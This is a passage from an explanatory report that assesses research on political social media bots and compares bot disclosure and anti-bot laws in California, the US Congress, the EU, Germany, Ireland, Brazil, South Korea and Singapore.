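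The team then took the most closely connected users, split them into supporters and opponents of independence according to who interacted with whom, and scored the tone of the messages. Bots concentrated on well-connected people on both sides, and their messages were negative on average to supporters and positive to opponents. Some hostile associations among the supporters' hashtags, including those around one meaning "they are beasts", came only from bots. Stella and colleagues concluded that bots were bombarding the independence side with violent content and worsening the conflict.

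The study's figures support a weaker conclusion. About three-quarters of the interactions it counted as going from bots to humans were retweets, in which a bot reposted something the person had written. The person saw nothing new, although the bot's followers may have. In both camps, the tone of the bots' messages matched the tone people were using with one another. The researchers read 2,413 of the tweets and found that bots had mainly passed on news headlines from prominent accounts. The police violence is enough to explain why the mood on Twitter collapsed that day. Bots probably amplified the anger, and the hostile hashtags suggest that some operators intended this.

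Stella and colleagues did not measure whether anyone became more hostile as a result. But *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), a review of research on bots, lists the Catalan referendum among the cases in which bots increased ideological polarization.

Kitzie, Karami and Mohammadi (2018), in *Life never matters in the DEMOCRATS MIND*, studied the aftermath of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, on 14 February 2018, which killed 17 people. Of 5,000 accounts that Botometer had classed as bots, only 557 had been retweeted. Twitter had verified 92 of those, so the researchers discarded them as likely misclassified. Further checks left 408 accounts and 36,627 retweets of their posts.

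Researchers read each distinct post and judged its apparent aim. Posts meant to provoke an angry or emotional response drew 58.6 percent of the retweets. Posts casting doubt on the media, the police or the FBI drew 17.9 percent, factual information 11 percent and conspiracy theories 4 percent. Some of the provocative posts supported gun control and others opposed it. Botometer classed 92.9 percent of the retweeters as human. The sample contained only bot posts that somebody had shared, so it cannot show whether bots' posts were angrier than people's. Many people were also angry after the school massacre.

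Vaccination is the best-known case of accounts arguing both sides. In 2018 David Broniatowski and colleagues found that Russian trolls and the more sophisticated bots tweeted about vaccines more often than ordinary users did. The review *Characteristics of Antivaccine Messages on Social Media* reports that the trolls posted equal numbers of messages for and against vaccination. According to *Prevalence of Health Misinformation on Social Media*, Broniatowski and colleagues argued that the trolls did this to sow discord, by making the two positions look equally respectable. The posts alone cannot establish that motive. The Internet Research Agency also used harmless posts to build audiences, and messages on a popular argument would have served that purpose too.

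The same research found that "content polluters", accounts that spread malware and unwanted advertising, posted antivaccine messages 75 percent more often than the average user. *Effects of Pope Francis' Religious Authority and Media Coverage* suggests a more ordinary motive for this, which is that alarming messages attract clicks. But the review of antivaccine messages cites another study in which 77 percent of the bots tweeting about vaccines were in favour of them, and mostly retweeted accounts that agreed. Some of these may not have been bots, since Gallwitz and Kreil found many doctors and nurses among the accounts that Botometer had flagged in a different set of vaccine tweets.

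### Did anyone change their mind?

To detect a change of opinion, researchers need to question the same people before and after they see the material and know which accounts to look for. Nobody had a reliable list of political bots, so the main studies of effects used Twitter's list of Internet Research Agency accounts, although people had run most of those by hand.

Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats in October 2017 and again in November. About 19 percent had interacted with at least one of the 4,256 Agency accounts that Twitter identified for the researchers, either directly, by liking or retweeting a post, or indirectly, for instance by following someone who mentioned one of these accounts. The researchers compared the 44 people who first interacted with an Agency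 account between the two surveys with 1,106 who never had. They found no significant change in any of six outcomes, which covered dislike of the other party, political ideology, and the political accounts that people followed.

Forty-four people are too few to reveal a small effect, although the result held when the team used looser definitions that included more people. The timing is a bigger limitation, because by late 2017 the election was a year past and Twitter had already removed many of the trolls. Bail said in PsyPost's *Study finds no evidence Russian troll campaign impacted polarization* (2019) that the results could not be used to draw conclusions about the 2016 election, other platforms, or effects on public trust and the news cycle.

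The people who interacted with trolls tended to follow politics closely and to follow accounts on their own side. The team thought the trolls might have failed because these people had little room to become more partisan. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* treats the same fact as a weakness of the study's design, because the people who saw the trolls were not like those who did not. It also cites a working paper that did find a correlation between contact from the Agency's automated accounts and later changes in how often people tweeted and in what tone.

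The surveys came from an earlier study, one of the few randomised experiments on bots. Bail and a partly different team had paid some respondents to follow a bot that retweeted prominent figures from the opposing party. Republicans who followed it became more conservative. So a bot can change opinions, at least when people are paid to read it, and the change can be in the opposite direction to the bot's message. However, this bot reposted real politicians and commentators, and its followers knew they were in a study.

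Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, used data from the 2016 campaign. A polling firm surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016, just before the election, and again afterwards, when it asked how they had voted. The team collected all 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed and searched them for material from the Agency. One percent of the respondents, about 15 people, received 70 percent of it. Strong Republicans received roughly nine times as much as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four Agency posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from American politicians.

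People with more Agency posts in their feeds did not move further towards Trump's positions on eight issues, or come to see the candidates as further apart. They were also no more likely to switch their vote to him. The lack of significant results may only mean there was too little data, so the team also calculated how large an effect they could rule out. For 17 of 18 outcomes, they could rule out a shift of more than 0.2 standard deviations, which would be six points on a 100-point scale if answers had a standard deviation of 30 points.

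This rules out mass conversion but not small effects. Eady and colleagues cite an experiment in which targeted issue advertisements moved opinions by about 0.01 standard deviations, one-twentieth of the limit. The Agency's posts could have worked as well as professional advertising without the survey detecting it.

The estimate for voting is similarly uncertain, a fall of 0.18 percentage points in the vote for Trump, with a 90 percent interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78. Eady and colleagues compare this with Trump's margin of 0.77 points in Wisconsin, but he won Michigan by only about 0.2. The vote estimate alone therefore cannot rule out an effect large enough to matter in a close state. The better reason to doubt such an effect is that most of the posts went to people who already supported Trump.

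### Effects that the surveys would miss

A survey of this size also misses strong effects on a few people. The Agency's pages drew Americans to rallies, but in a country of about 245 million adults, a survey would probably not include any of a few hundred people. Neither study could detect indirect influence, such as a journalist quoting a troll or a hashtag reaching the trending list, because people who never saw an Agency post would count as unexposed. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, which damaged trust in the election. If they are right, exaggerated counts of Russian bots would have added to the harm.

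Recent work has examined whether bots damage political movements, instead of whether they change opinions. *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (2024) reported that bots worsened activists' mood but did not reduce their participation. Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres (2026), in *Social bots weaken activist cohesion*, examined retweets among core participants in the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, after the police killing of George Floyd. For each of 3,291 people, they measured how many of that person's contacts were connected to one another, at the peak of the protests on 7 and 8 June and again at the start of September. They also counted the links between those contacts and bots during the peak. People whose contacts had more links to bots later lost more of the connections among those contacts. The study found the same pattern in several hundred tightly knit communities,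 and the loss was greatest among supporters of the movement.

Li and colleagues suggest that bots may weaken movements by dissolving ties between people, without changing anyone's beliefs. The evidence is observational, and a cluster of users that formed around a briefly popular hashtag could both attract more bots and break up sooner. A shared retweet is also a weak sign of a relationship. The study's detector classed 55 percent of the 92,078 core accounts as bots, or 42 percent at a stricter threshold. If some of those were busy human activists, the study would have counted their activity as exposure to bots and left their ties out of the human network.

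## What did the labelling laws and proposals require?

Nobody could count political bots reliably or show that they had changed many votes, but requiring bots to identify themselves seemed to impose little burden and did not depend on doing either. The idea reached a wide readership in 2017 through two columns in The New York Times. In July Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, published *Please Prove You're Not a Robot* (2017). Wu complained about bots that bought up Broadway tickets, Twitter bots that tried to turn MacronLeaks into a scandal, and software that used stolen identities to flood a federal agency with comments against net neutrality. He proposed a "Blade Runner" law, named after the film about artificial humans who pass for real ones, that would make it illegal to run a program that hides what it is and poses as a person.

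In September 2017 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, proposed three rules for AI systems in *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*. One required an AI system to clearly disclose that it is not human. Etzioni gave the example of Jill Watson, a program that worked as a teaching assistant on an online course at Georgia Tech in 2016 and that students mistook for a person.

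Both rules applied only to bots that concealed what they were, so a bot that posted accurate train times while posing as a commuter would break them, but a clearly labelled bot that lied would not. Etzioni also cited DeepDrumpf, a Twitter bot that impersonated Donald Trump as a joke, as a reason for his rule, and made no exception for humour. He did not explain who would find undisclosed bots. Legislators had to settle these points, and in California they changed their minds several times in six months.

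### How California's bill shrank

Robert Hertzberg, a Democratic state senator from Los Angeles, introduced Senate Bill 1001 on 5 February 2018 as a minor amendment to the rules on returning wine to sellers. In March he replaced the whole text with a bill about bots. CalMatters' *SB 1001* (2018) reproduces each version with the changes marked:

| Draft (2018) | What counted as a bot | What the operator could not do | What platforms had to do |
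|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Software designed to act like a human so well that a reasonable person could not tell | Use it to mislead people without disclosing that it was not human | Sites with 50 million American visitors a month had to take users' reports, respond within 72 hours and send the Attorney General bimonthly reports |
| 26 April | An online account that was either automated or designed to look like a person's | Mislead people about its artificial identity; the law presumed this intent unless the operator disclosed | The same |
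| 25 May | The same | The same, but the law no longer presumed intent when an operator stayed silent | Sites of any size had to respond within 72 hours, but reported to the Attorney General only on request |
| 21 June | An automated account on an online platform, designed to look like a person's | Mislead people about its identity in order to deceive them about content, for a sale or a vote | Nothing |
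| 24 August | An account whose actions or posts, all or nearly all of them, do not come from a person | The same as in June | Nothing |

The March draft covered all bots, whatever they posted. Its supporters relied on the disputed estimates of bot numbers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001* (2018), an analysis for an April hearing, put the share of "fake" Twitter accounts at as many as 15 percent. The researchers it cited had estimated the share of automated accounts, including honest ones. Techwire's *Senate OKs Bill Targeting Social Media Bots* reported another argument for the bill, that 600 bots linked to Russian accounts had spread misinformation after the Parkland shooting. That figure matches the number of accounts on Hamilton 68's secret list, which included real people.

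Trade groups for technology companies, grocers and advertisers opposed the bill, as did the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. In an April letter, EFF (2018) gave examples of harmless bots that did not announce themselves, including one that tweeted poetry and one that tricked people into arguing with it for hours. The April redraft made the bill too broad in another way, because the phrase "designed to look like a person's" also covered parody accounts that humans ran by hand.

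The most serious objection was to the 72-hour rule, which gave a platform three days after receiving a report to label the account, remove it or leave it alone. EFF compared this to the notice-and-takedown system in American copyright law, and argued that a platform in a hurry would delete the account because deletion always satisfied the rule. The signals that platforms use to spot bots, such as mouse movements, typing rhythm and internet addresses, can also misclassify people who dictate their posts because of a disability or hide their location for privacy. EFF expected trolls to report their opponents, as they already did with other complaint procedures. People who were wrongly flagged might then have to give up their anonymity by proving their identity to get their accounts back.

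More than half of the accounts that a bot detector flags can belong to people, which supports this objection. User reports could improve accuracy if people mostly reported actual bots, but a campaign of malicious reports would reduce it.

Hertzberg gave up the platform duties reluctantly. In *The California lawmaker who wants to call a bot a bot* (Eaves, 2018), he said that a duty to find undisclosed bots was what "would make it meaningful", and that lobbyists for Twitter and Facebook were fighting that duty. He thought that most companies could easily test whether a user was human, and that any company that could not should have to explain why. When Eaves asked whether platforms sometimes really couldn't tell, he said he didn't know. Another bill that year, AB 1950, would have gone further than any of his drafts by requiring social media sites to identify accounts controlled by software,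 mark them and link each one to a real person.

The Assembly passed Hertzberg's bill by 64 votes to 14 on 30 August, the Senate approved the changes the next day, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it on 28 September. It came into force on 1 July 2019.

### What the enacted text covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) prohibits a certain kind of deception using bots, though people usually describe it as a law that makes bots identify themselves. Operators have no duty to disclose a bot unless they are using it to deceive people in the prohibited way, and disclosing it gives them a complete defence.

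The law defines a bot as an automated online account of which "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts are "not the result of a person". This excludes the employees of the Internet Research Agency, who typed their posts, and most cyborg accounts. EFF welcomed the wording because it would not cover scheduled tweets or holiday auto-replies. But if a scheduled tweet is the result of a person because a person wrote it, an operator could say the same of a network of accounts that repeat slogans a person wrote in advance. The law also defines "person" to include companies and governments, so, read literally, a company's bot might always be the result of a person. A court would probably reject that reading because it would leave the law with almost nothing to regulate.

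To break the law, the operator must also use the bot to communicate or interact with someone in California. The operator must intend to hide from that person that the account is artificial, and must do so in order to deceive them knowingly about what the message says. The condition about content appeared in June. Because of it, an unlabelled bot that posts only accurate statements does not obviously break the law, even if thousands of readers mistake it for a person. Hertzberg told Eaves in August that he did not want to control "one bit" of what anyone said, but by then his bill required a prosecutor to show deception about what the bot had said.

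The deception must also be meant to encourage a purchase or sale of goods or services, or to influence a vote in an election. The law does not cover agitation on a public issue unless a prosecutor can connect it to a vote, so it would be hard to prosecute Hertzberg's own leading example, bots that argued both sides of the gun debate after Parkland. The commercial provision may cover more than its drafters intended. Cooley's *California Regulates Online Bots*, a law firm's guidance for businesses, warned that a customer service bot that gently encourages customers to spend more might count.

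If an operator discloses, the disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot deals with. Earlier drafts specified type sizes and colours, and a notice of at least four seconds in videos. Hertzberg's office had shown what a label might look like by setting up its own Twitter bot, whose profile began "I AM A BOT".

SB 1001's threshold of 10 million American visitors a month does not seem to limit its prohibition, which would therefore cover a deceptive bot on a small local forum. EFF reported the opposite, that the law applied only to platforms of that size. The June draft defined a bot as an account on an "online platform". The California Legislature's August draft added the threshold to the definition of "online platform" but removed that term from the definition of a bot. The prohibition now covers any bot "online", which means on any public website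 or app. Outside its own definition, "online platform" appears in the enacted text only in the clause that exempts service providers of such platforms from any duty under the law.

### Two bots under the law

Suppose a campaign worker in Fresno sets up 200 automated accounts under invented local names. In the week before an election, the accounts post that a candidate for the county board plans to close the hospital, which the worker knows is false. This is illegal because the worker is using automated accounts to reach Californians, trying to pass them off as real neighbours, and deliberately lying to influence a vote.

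Small changes to the scheme would make it legal or leave its legality in doubt. If the worker hires students to type the posts, the accounts are not bots. If each profile clearly states that it is automated, the worker has a defence, even though the claim about the hospital is still false. If the accounts spread a true but damaging fact about the candidate, a prosecutor would have to argue that a fake neighbour's endorsement is itself deception about content, and the law's text leaves this unclear. If they post the same lie two years before any election, it becomes hard to prove a link to a vote.

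An unlabelled bot that scrambles the governor's speeches into nonsense and posts the result under a name resembling the governor's is legal, even though it may fool some readers, because it sells nothing and isn't trying to influence a vote. Even during an election campaign, satire is not knowing deception if its author expects readers to recognise it. Under the March draft, the same bot could have been illegal if its author meant to fool people and a reasonable person could not tell that it was a machine.

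### Enforcement and later amendments

SB 1001 contains no penalty of its own. Cooley's lawyers expected the Attorney General and local prosecutors to use California's unfair competition law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. SB 1001 does not define a violation, but if each of the 200 Fresno accounts counted as one, the maximum would be $500,000. Private individuals can sue under the unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property. A customer cheated by a sales bot might qualify, but a voter misled by a political bot almost certainly would not, so enforcing the law's election provisions depends on public prosecutors.

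Prosecutors do not seem to have made much use of California's SB 1001. In July 2025 the state Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025) reviewed the law to assess a bill that would replace most of it, and cited no case brought under it. A committee analysis is not a search of court records, but it would probably have mentioned a successful prosecution. Enforcement is difficult because a prosecutor has to identify the person behind the account, who may be abroad, and then prove what that person intended. Platforms have the best evidence, but the law does not require them to look for it. *I Smell a Bot*, a comment in the Houston Law Review, judged the law beneficial overall but doubted that transparency alone would be adequate in the long run.

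AB 410, by Assembly member Lori Wilson, would have removed the intent conditions. A bot would have had to disclose that it was a bot in its first communication with a person, answer truthfully if asked about its identity, and never try to mislead anyone about it. The bill would also have set a penalty of 1,000 dollars per violation and repealed the clause that exempted platforms' service providers. Microsoft supported it, and the committee knew of no opponents. The Assembly passed it 77 to 2, but according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025), a Senate committee held it on 29 August 2025 and it went no further that year.

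AB 410 also redefined a bot as an account or application that a reasonable person could take for a human and whose output comes almost entirely from generative AI, meaning software that produces new text, images or sound. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025), legislators in 2018 mainly worried about deceptive influence on commerce and politics, and generative AI had since made bots much more widespread. The new definition would have covered conversational programs in medicine or customer service, which SB 1001 often misses. But it would have dropped the simple scripted accounts that SB 1001 was written for, such as networks that only retweet or that repeat 50 slogans written by a person, because they don't generate new content.

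California instead added laws for particular kinds of chatbot. By 2026, operators of "companion" chatbots had to disclose that the chatbot was artificial if a reasonable user would otherwise be misled. On 28 September 2026 the state enacted AB 1609. According to CalMatters' summary, *AB 1609* (2026), the law bars businesses with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue from presenting a customer service chatbot as human, and requires disclosure where a reasonable person would be fooled. Public prosecutors can seek up to 5,000 dollars for a first violation and 10,000 for each later one. The summary still lists SB 1001's prohibition as existing law. A 2025 Texas law on artificial intelligence required state agencies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. These newer duties are more enforceable than SB 1001 because they fall on organisations that prosecutors can easily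 find, but they do little about anonymous political accounts.

### Feinstein's bill and Warner's paper

US Senator Dianne Feinstein of California introduced the Bot Disclosure and Accountability Act on 25 June 2018. Half of the bill restricted the use of bots by candidates, parties and other political groups, and the other half concerned disclosure. Her announcement, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Feinstein Bill Would Regulate Social Media Bots Designed to Influence U.S. Elections*, said the bill would require social media companies to disclose every bot on their platforms.

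The bill left the definition of a bot to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. It referred only to an "automated software program or process intended to impersonate or replicate human activity online", and required a definition broad enough not to be "limited to current technology". The Cato Institute's *New Bill Would Ban Internet Bots Speech* objected that automation ranges from scheduled posts to programs that argue with climate change sceptics, and that Congress ought to make the hard political decision about where on that scale an account becomes a bot. The drafters had a reason to delegate, since a definition fixed in 2018 could soon have become outdated, a problem that AB 410 tried to solve in California. But delegation meant that nobody who voted on the bill could know whether it covered scheduled tweets.

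Feinstein reintroduced the bill in July 2019. A House version followed in September from Representative Elissa Slotkin and three colleagues, containing only the disclosure half. Under the *Bot Disclosure and Accountability Act of 2019*, the FTC would have had a year to write regulations requiring each social media provider to:

- make users who run such software give clear notice of it to anyone who might be exposed to it, and provide a way to do so
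- identify, assess and verify whether software was conducting any user's activity
- take reasonable steps against undisclosed bots, which could include suspending the account, and remove their posts
- let a human user show that they had complied, before the provider acted or immediately afterwards

Hertzberg wanted the duty to verify but could not get it. It would have applied to websites of any size that connect users for dialogue or sharing information, and Cato's writers pointed out that this would include a local newspaper with a comments page. They also argued that a company facing FTC penalties for missing bots would remove more accounts than necessary. The right of reply would have helped people whom a provider had misclassified, but some of them might have had to argue their case after losing their posts.

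Unlike SB 1001, the bill applied whether or not a bot deceived people about content and aimed to sell something or win votes. Both the Fresno network and the parody bot would have needed labels, unless the FTC had written an exception for satire. This wider scope made free speech objections stronger. Both of Feinstein's versions died in the Senate commerce committee, according to LegiScan's *Bot Disclosure and Accountability Act of 2018* (2018) and its record of the 2019 bill. Each had a Democratic sponsor and no Republican support. The House version did not become law either.

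In the summer of 2018, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, circulated a draft paper of policy options, *Potential Policy Proposals for Regulation of Social Media and Technology Firms*. He suggested that platforms should have a duty to label bots, both the accounts on their services and bots that they supplied themselves, such as Google's Duplex, an assistant that made telephone calls in a lifelike voice. Putting the duty on platforms instead of operators avoids relying on the honesty of people who run deceptive accounts, but labelling those accounts then depends entirely on detecting them.

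Warner's paper listed a separate duty to identify inauthentic accounts, including those that people ran by hand under false identities. Platforms would have had to tell the public and advertisers how many they found. This duty would have covered the Internet Research Agency's trolls, whom no bot-labelling rule covered. Warner acknowledged that platforms might start demanding proof of identity from everyone, and he thought the rule would need to distinguish deceptive accounts from satire. The paper was a list of ideas to provoke discussion, and the labelling duty did not become federal law.

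### Europe's rules

The European Union began with a voluntary scheme, the Code of Practice on Disinformation, which Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed in October 2018. One of its stated aims was to establish clear marking systems for bots, so that people could not confuse their activity with human interaction. But signatories committed only to adopt and enforce clear policies on identity and the misuse of automated bots, and to publish rules on what automation they did not permit. A company could meet these commitments by banning some bots and labelling none. The Code had no penalties, and Twitter left it in 2023. In 2025 the EU made a revised version part of how it supervises the largest platforms under its Digital Services Act.

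Germany adopted the law closest to Wu's idea. The Interstate Media Treaty, an agreement among the German states that took effect in November 2020, requires a label on automated posts in social networks if the account looks like one meant for use by a person. The label must accompany the post itself, so a line in the profile is not enough. The rule also covers messages that a person wrote in advance and software sent out, including the prewritten slogans that SB 1001 misses. Larger social networks must ensure that such posts are labelled. The rule applies whether or not the operator intended to deceive, and it is not limited to elections or sales. The Fresno accounts would break it even if every post were true, and so would the parody bot if it used an ordinary personal profile with no notice.

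The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the widest reach. Under Article 50, companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark generated text, images, sound and video in a form that machines can detect. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these duties.

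Article 50 of the EU AI Act comes close to Etzioni's rule, but it applies only to AI systems, which the Act defines by their ability to infer how to produce an output. A script that retweets one account from 500 others on a fixed schedule infers nothing, so it probably falls outside the article. If the same 500 accounts posted text from a language model, the Act would require disclosure in many cases, but the requirement would work only if the operator obeyed it or somebody could identify the operator.

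## Who tried to ban bots, and which bots?

A labelling rule lets a bot keep posting as long as it is labelled as a bot. Some people wanted to ban bots instead, but they disagreed about which ones. Roger McNamee, a technology investor, wanted to ban bots that posed as humans. Legislators in the United States, Ireland and Brazil tried to keep bots out of political campaigns, regardless of what the bots posted. Singapore made it a crime to build a bot for spreading false statements. Twitter and Facebook removed millions of accounts under their own rules.

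### Bots that pose as people

McNamee was an early investor in Facebook who had turned against it. In Washington Monthly's *How to Fix Facebook Before It Fixes Us* (2018), he listed eight ideas for regulation, the first of which was a ban on bots that impersonate humans. He argued that bots distorted public debate in a way that no number of anonymous leaflets could. At a minimum, he wanted legislators to require labels on all bots, let users block them, and make platforms liable for the harm bots caused.

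The ban and the label are similar, because a bot that announces itself is no longer impersonating anyone. McNamee's ban would therefore have covered much the same accounts as Tim Wu's "Blade Runner" law. The fallback, a label on "all bots", was broader in one respect, because it would also have applied to an account that posts train times and that nobody had mistaken for a person.

The blocking idea got the least attention and was probably the most practical. Twitter users could already block accounts one at a time. A switch that hid every suspected bot would still have needed a detector, but people wrongly flagged as bots would have lost some readers and kept their accounts. Liability would have been much harder to apply, since a court would have had to determine how much harm a particular bot had done. McNamee treated the harm as settled, writing that Russians had used the platforms to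 "shift outcomes" in the Brexit referendum and the American election. Later survey evidence on Russian trolls in America does not support that claim.

### Keeping bots out of campaigns

As The Washington Times (2019) described them, the campaign provisions in the 2019 version of Dianne Feinstein's Bot Disclosure and Accountability Act would have stopped candidates and their campaigns from using bots to publish or spread any message to the public. According to the U.S. Congress summary, candidates and parties also could not have bought, sold, solicited or accepted the software. The limits on political committees, corporations and unions were narrower, covering messages for or against a candidate and other "electioneering" communications. A union could therefore have run a bot about the minimum wage but not one that told members how to vote, while a candidate could have run neither.

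Depending on how the Federal Trade Commission defined a bot, the ban could have covered a campaign account that automatically reposted a candidate's press releases, even if it was labelled as automated. The Cato Institute compared the ban to forbidding parties to use megaphones at rallies. The comparison suits an openly automated account but fits a network of 200 invented neighbours poorly, because a megaphone makes one speaker louder and everybody can see who is holding it.

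Nextgov's *Feinstein bill bans bots* pointed out that the 2018 bill did nothing about campaigns that paid human trolls to do the same work as bots. Nextgov also found it unclear whether the bill covered super PACs, which raise unlimited money to support candidates but are legally separate from their campaigns. The summary of the 2019 bill refers to political committees in general, which in American law include super PACs.

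Feinstein justified the bill by citing Russia's actions, but this part of it applied to American campaigns and would have done nothing to stop a foreign operation. It would have been easier to enforce than most rules about bots. A campaign has a treasurer and must report its spending, so investigators could have found a payment to a bot vendor without having to detect the bots themselves. The House version dropped the ban, and its sponsors described the remaining disclosure rule as a "minimal burden" on free speech.

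Ireland considered a similar ban earlier. In December 2017 James Lawless, an opposition member of the Dáil, the lower house of parliament, introduced a bill that mostly concerned political advertising online. In the debate recorded in the Oireachtas' *Online Advertising and Social Media (Transparency) Bill 2017* (2017), he explained that Section 6 would make it an offence to deliberately and systematically use software to run 25 or more fake accounts for a political end, as though each belonged to a different person. Political ends included elections, referendums, votes in parliament and industrial disputes. The Irish News' *New laws propose five years in prison for spreading fake news* (2017) gave the penalties as a €500 fine or six months in jail for a minor breach, rising to €10,000 and up to five years for a serious one.

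That headline was wrong about the offence. Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, made a similar mistake and then published a correction. Lawless told the Dáil that the legislation was "ideologically and content neutral", so using 25 hidden accounts would have been illegal whether they spread true or false claims. He also said, wrongly, that up to 126 million false Facebook accounts had been involved in influencing the American election. That figure was Facebook's estimate of how many people might have seen the Russian material.

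On the day of the debate, *Bots, Fake News, Toxic Speech and Regulatory Dilemmas* (2017), from the Dublin journalism institute FuJo, attacked the bill. It described three people or groups who might write the same script: a volunteer with no money who supports an independent candidate, the weaker side in a labour dispute that the press has ignored, and a foreign power. All three would break the law, but the Irish police could reach only the first two. This is a good objection to the bill's usefulness but a weaker defence of the volunteer, whose invented supporters would mislead voters however small the budget. The volunteer could also have stayed within the law by running 24 accounts.

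The Irish government opposed the online advertising and social media bill. Communications minister Denis Naughten objected mainly to its advertising rules, but he also argued that an account's owner was hard to identify and that both the owner and the platform would often be abroad (*Speech by Minister for Communications Denis Naughten*, 2017). The Dáil voted against the government by 58 to 56 (The Irish Times, *Government defeated on online advertising and social media bill*). The bill then went to committee and was still there in March 2021, according to the Oireachtas record.

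As *The regulation of online political advertising* (Lynch, 2021) noted, the government's own proposals built on the 2017 bill. They became the Electoral Reform Act 2022, which replaced the ban on networks with an offence of using an undisclosed bot to mislead voters or influence a vote, so a campaign may run bots if it discloses them. The act's definition of a bot repeats much of California's wording, including the phrase "all or substantially all" (Irish Statute Book, 2022).

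The Act also gave Ireland's Electoral Commission powers over platforms during election campaigns. The Commission could order a platform to tell its users that undisclosed bots were operating, or to take reasonable steps to stop manipulative behaviour. If a page had already been the subject of two notices or orders, the Commission could have access to it blocked. It could also ask the High Court to enforce an order against someone abroad, which answers part of Naughten's objection.

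The Irish Times reported in *New election laws delayed after EU and social media giants object* (2023) that the government had held these powers back after objections from the European Commission and the platforms. In 2025 the government told The Journal (2025) that it intended to amend the law that year. The bot offence was still in the text in October 2025, according to the Law Reform Commission's *Electoral Reform Act 2022* (2022), but by then Ireland had repealed the separate part on political advertising.

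Brazil enacted a rule against bots in campaigns without using the word "bot". An October 2017 amendment to its elections law barred anyone from using digital tools that the platform itself did not supply, even free ones, to change the content or reach of election propaganda. Fines ran from 5,000 to 30,000 reais, or twice the sum spent if that was more, and a candidate who knew about the scheme could be fined too. The rule depends on where the tool came from, so nobody has to decide how much automation makes an account a bot. A campaign could still buy promotion from Facebook but could not hire 500 accounts to share a post. During the 2018 presidential campaign, attention shifted to WhatsApp. The newspaper Folha de S.Paulo reported that businesses were paying for bulk WhatsApp messages against the Workers' Party. The electoral court's rules of December 2019 banned bulk messaging without the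 recipient's consent.

South Korea had the clearest case of a political figure tied to automated amplification. A blogger known as Druking and his associates used a program to click "like" or "dislike" tens of millions of times on comments beneath news articles on Naver, the country's largest web portal. In January 2019 a court sentenced Kim Kyoung-soo, a provincial governor close to President Moon Jae-in, to two years in prison for conspiring with them, and the Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2021. Members of the National Assembly proposed new laws against comment manipulation, but prosecutors relied on an existing offense, obstructing a business by interfering with its computers. Naver was the legal victim, and it did not matter whether the comments, many of them written by other people, were true. Naver responded in April 2018 by limiting each account to 50 likes a day and three comments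 per article.

### Singapore's offence of making a bot that lies

Singapore's Parliament passed the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act in May 2019, and it came into force on 2 October. Section 8, set out in the Parliament of Singapore's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Bill* (2019), makes it a crime to make or alter a bot intending to use it to communicate a false statement of fact in Singapore, or to enable someone else to do so. The offence applies to people abroad as well as in Singapore.

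Singapore's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2019) defines a bot very broadly, as "a computer program made or altered for the purpose of running automated tasks". That covers a spreadsheet macro or a mailing-list program as well as the software behind a fake Twitter account. The program need not control an account or pass for a person, so labelling it as a bot is no defence. The offence is limited only by the maker's intention and the falsity of the statement. Falsity is also defined broadly and includes statements that are misleading or only partly false.

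The Act sets separate penalties for spreading a falsehood, under section 7, and for making a bot to spread one. An individual faces a fine, a prison term or both.

| Offence | Must harm be likely? | Maximum for an individual | Maximum for an organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading a falsehood (section 7) | Yes | S$50,000, 5 years | S$500,000 |
| The same, with a bot or fake account used to speed it up | Yes | S$100,000, 10 years | S$1 million |
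| Making or altering a bot to spread a falsehood (section 8) | No | S$30,000, 3 years | S$500,000 |
| The same, where the falsehood is likely to cause harm | Yes | S$60,000, 6 years | S$1 million |

"Harm" here means one of six things, such as damage to national security or public health, influence on a national election, or a loss of public confidence in the government. Typing a harmless lie is not an offence under section 7, but writing a program to post the same lie is an offence under section 8, even if the program never runs. Section 8 does not cover someone who uses a ready-made bot without altering it, so that person would have to be prosecuted under section 7, with proof of likely harm.

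Section 8 is unclear about whether the maker must know that the statement is false. Section 7 applies to anyone "knowing or having reason to believe" that it is, but section 8 mentions only intention. The better reading is that the maker must intend to communicate a falsehood, and so must know that it is one. If the maker only had to intend to post a statement that turned out to be false, the maker of a weather bot whose thermometer broke would be a criminal, which Parliament is very unlikely to have meant. If the better reading is right, an offence under section 8 is harder to prove than one under section 7, because a programmer who had good reason to doubt a client's slogans but never checked them might not be guilty under it.

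Suppose the campaign worker from Fresno moves to Singapore and writes a program for 200 accounts that will falsely claim a candidate for Parliament plans to close a hospital. The worker commits the section 8 offence on finishing the program, and the higher penalty applies because the claim is likely to influence an election. Labelling every profile "automated account" would be a defence in California but not in Singapore. If the worker instead hires students to type the posts under invented names, section 8 no longer applies, but section 7 does, and its top penalty covers fake accounts as well as bots. The Act therefore covers human trolls, whom the labelling laws missed. If the accounts post something true, neither offence applies.

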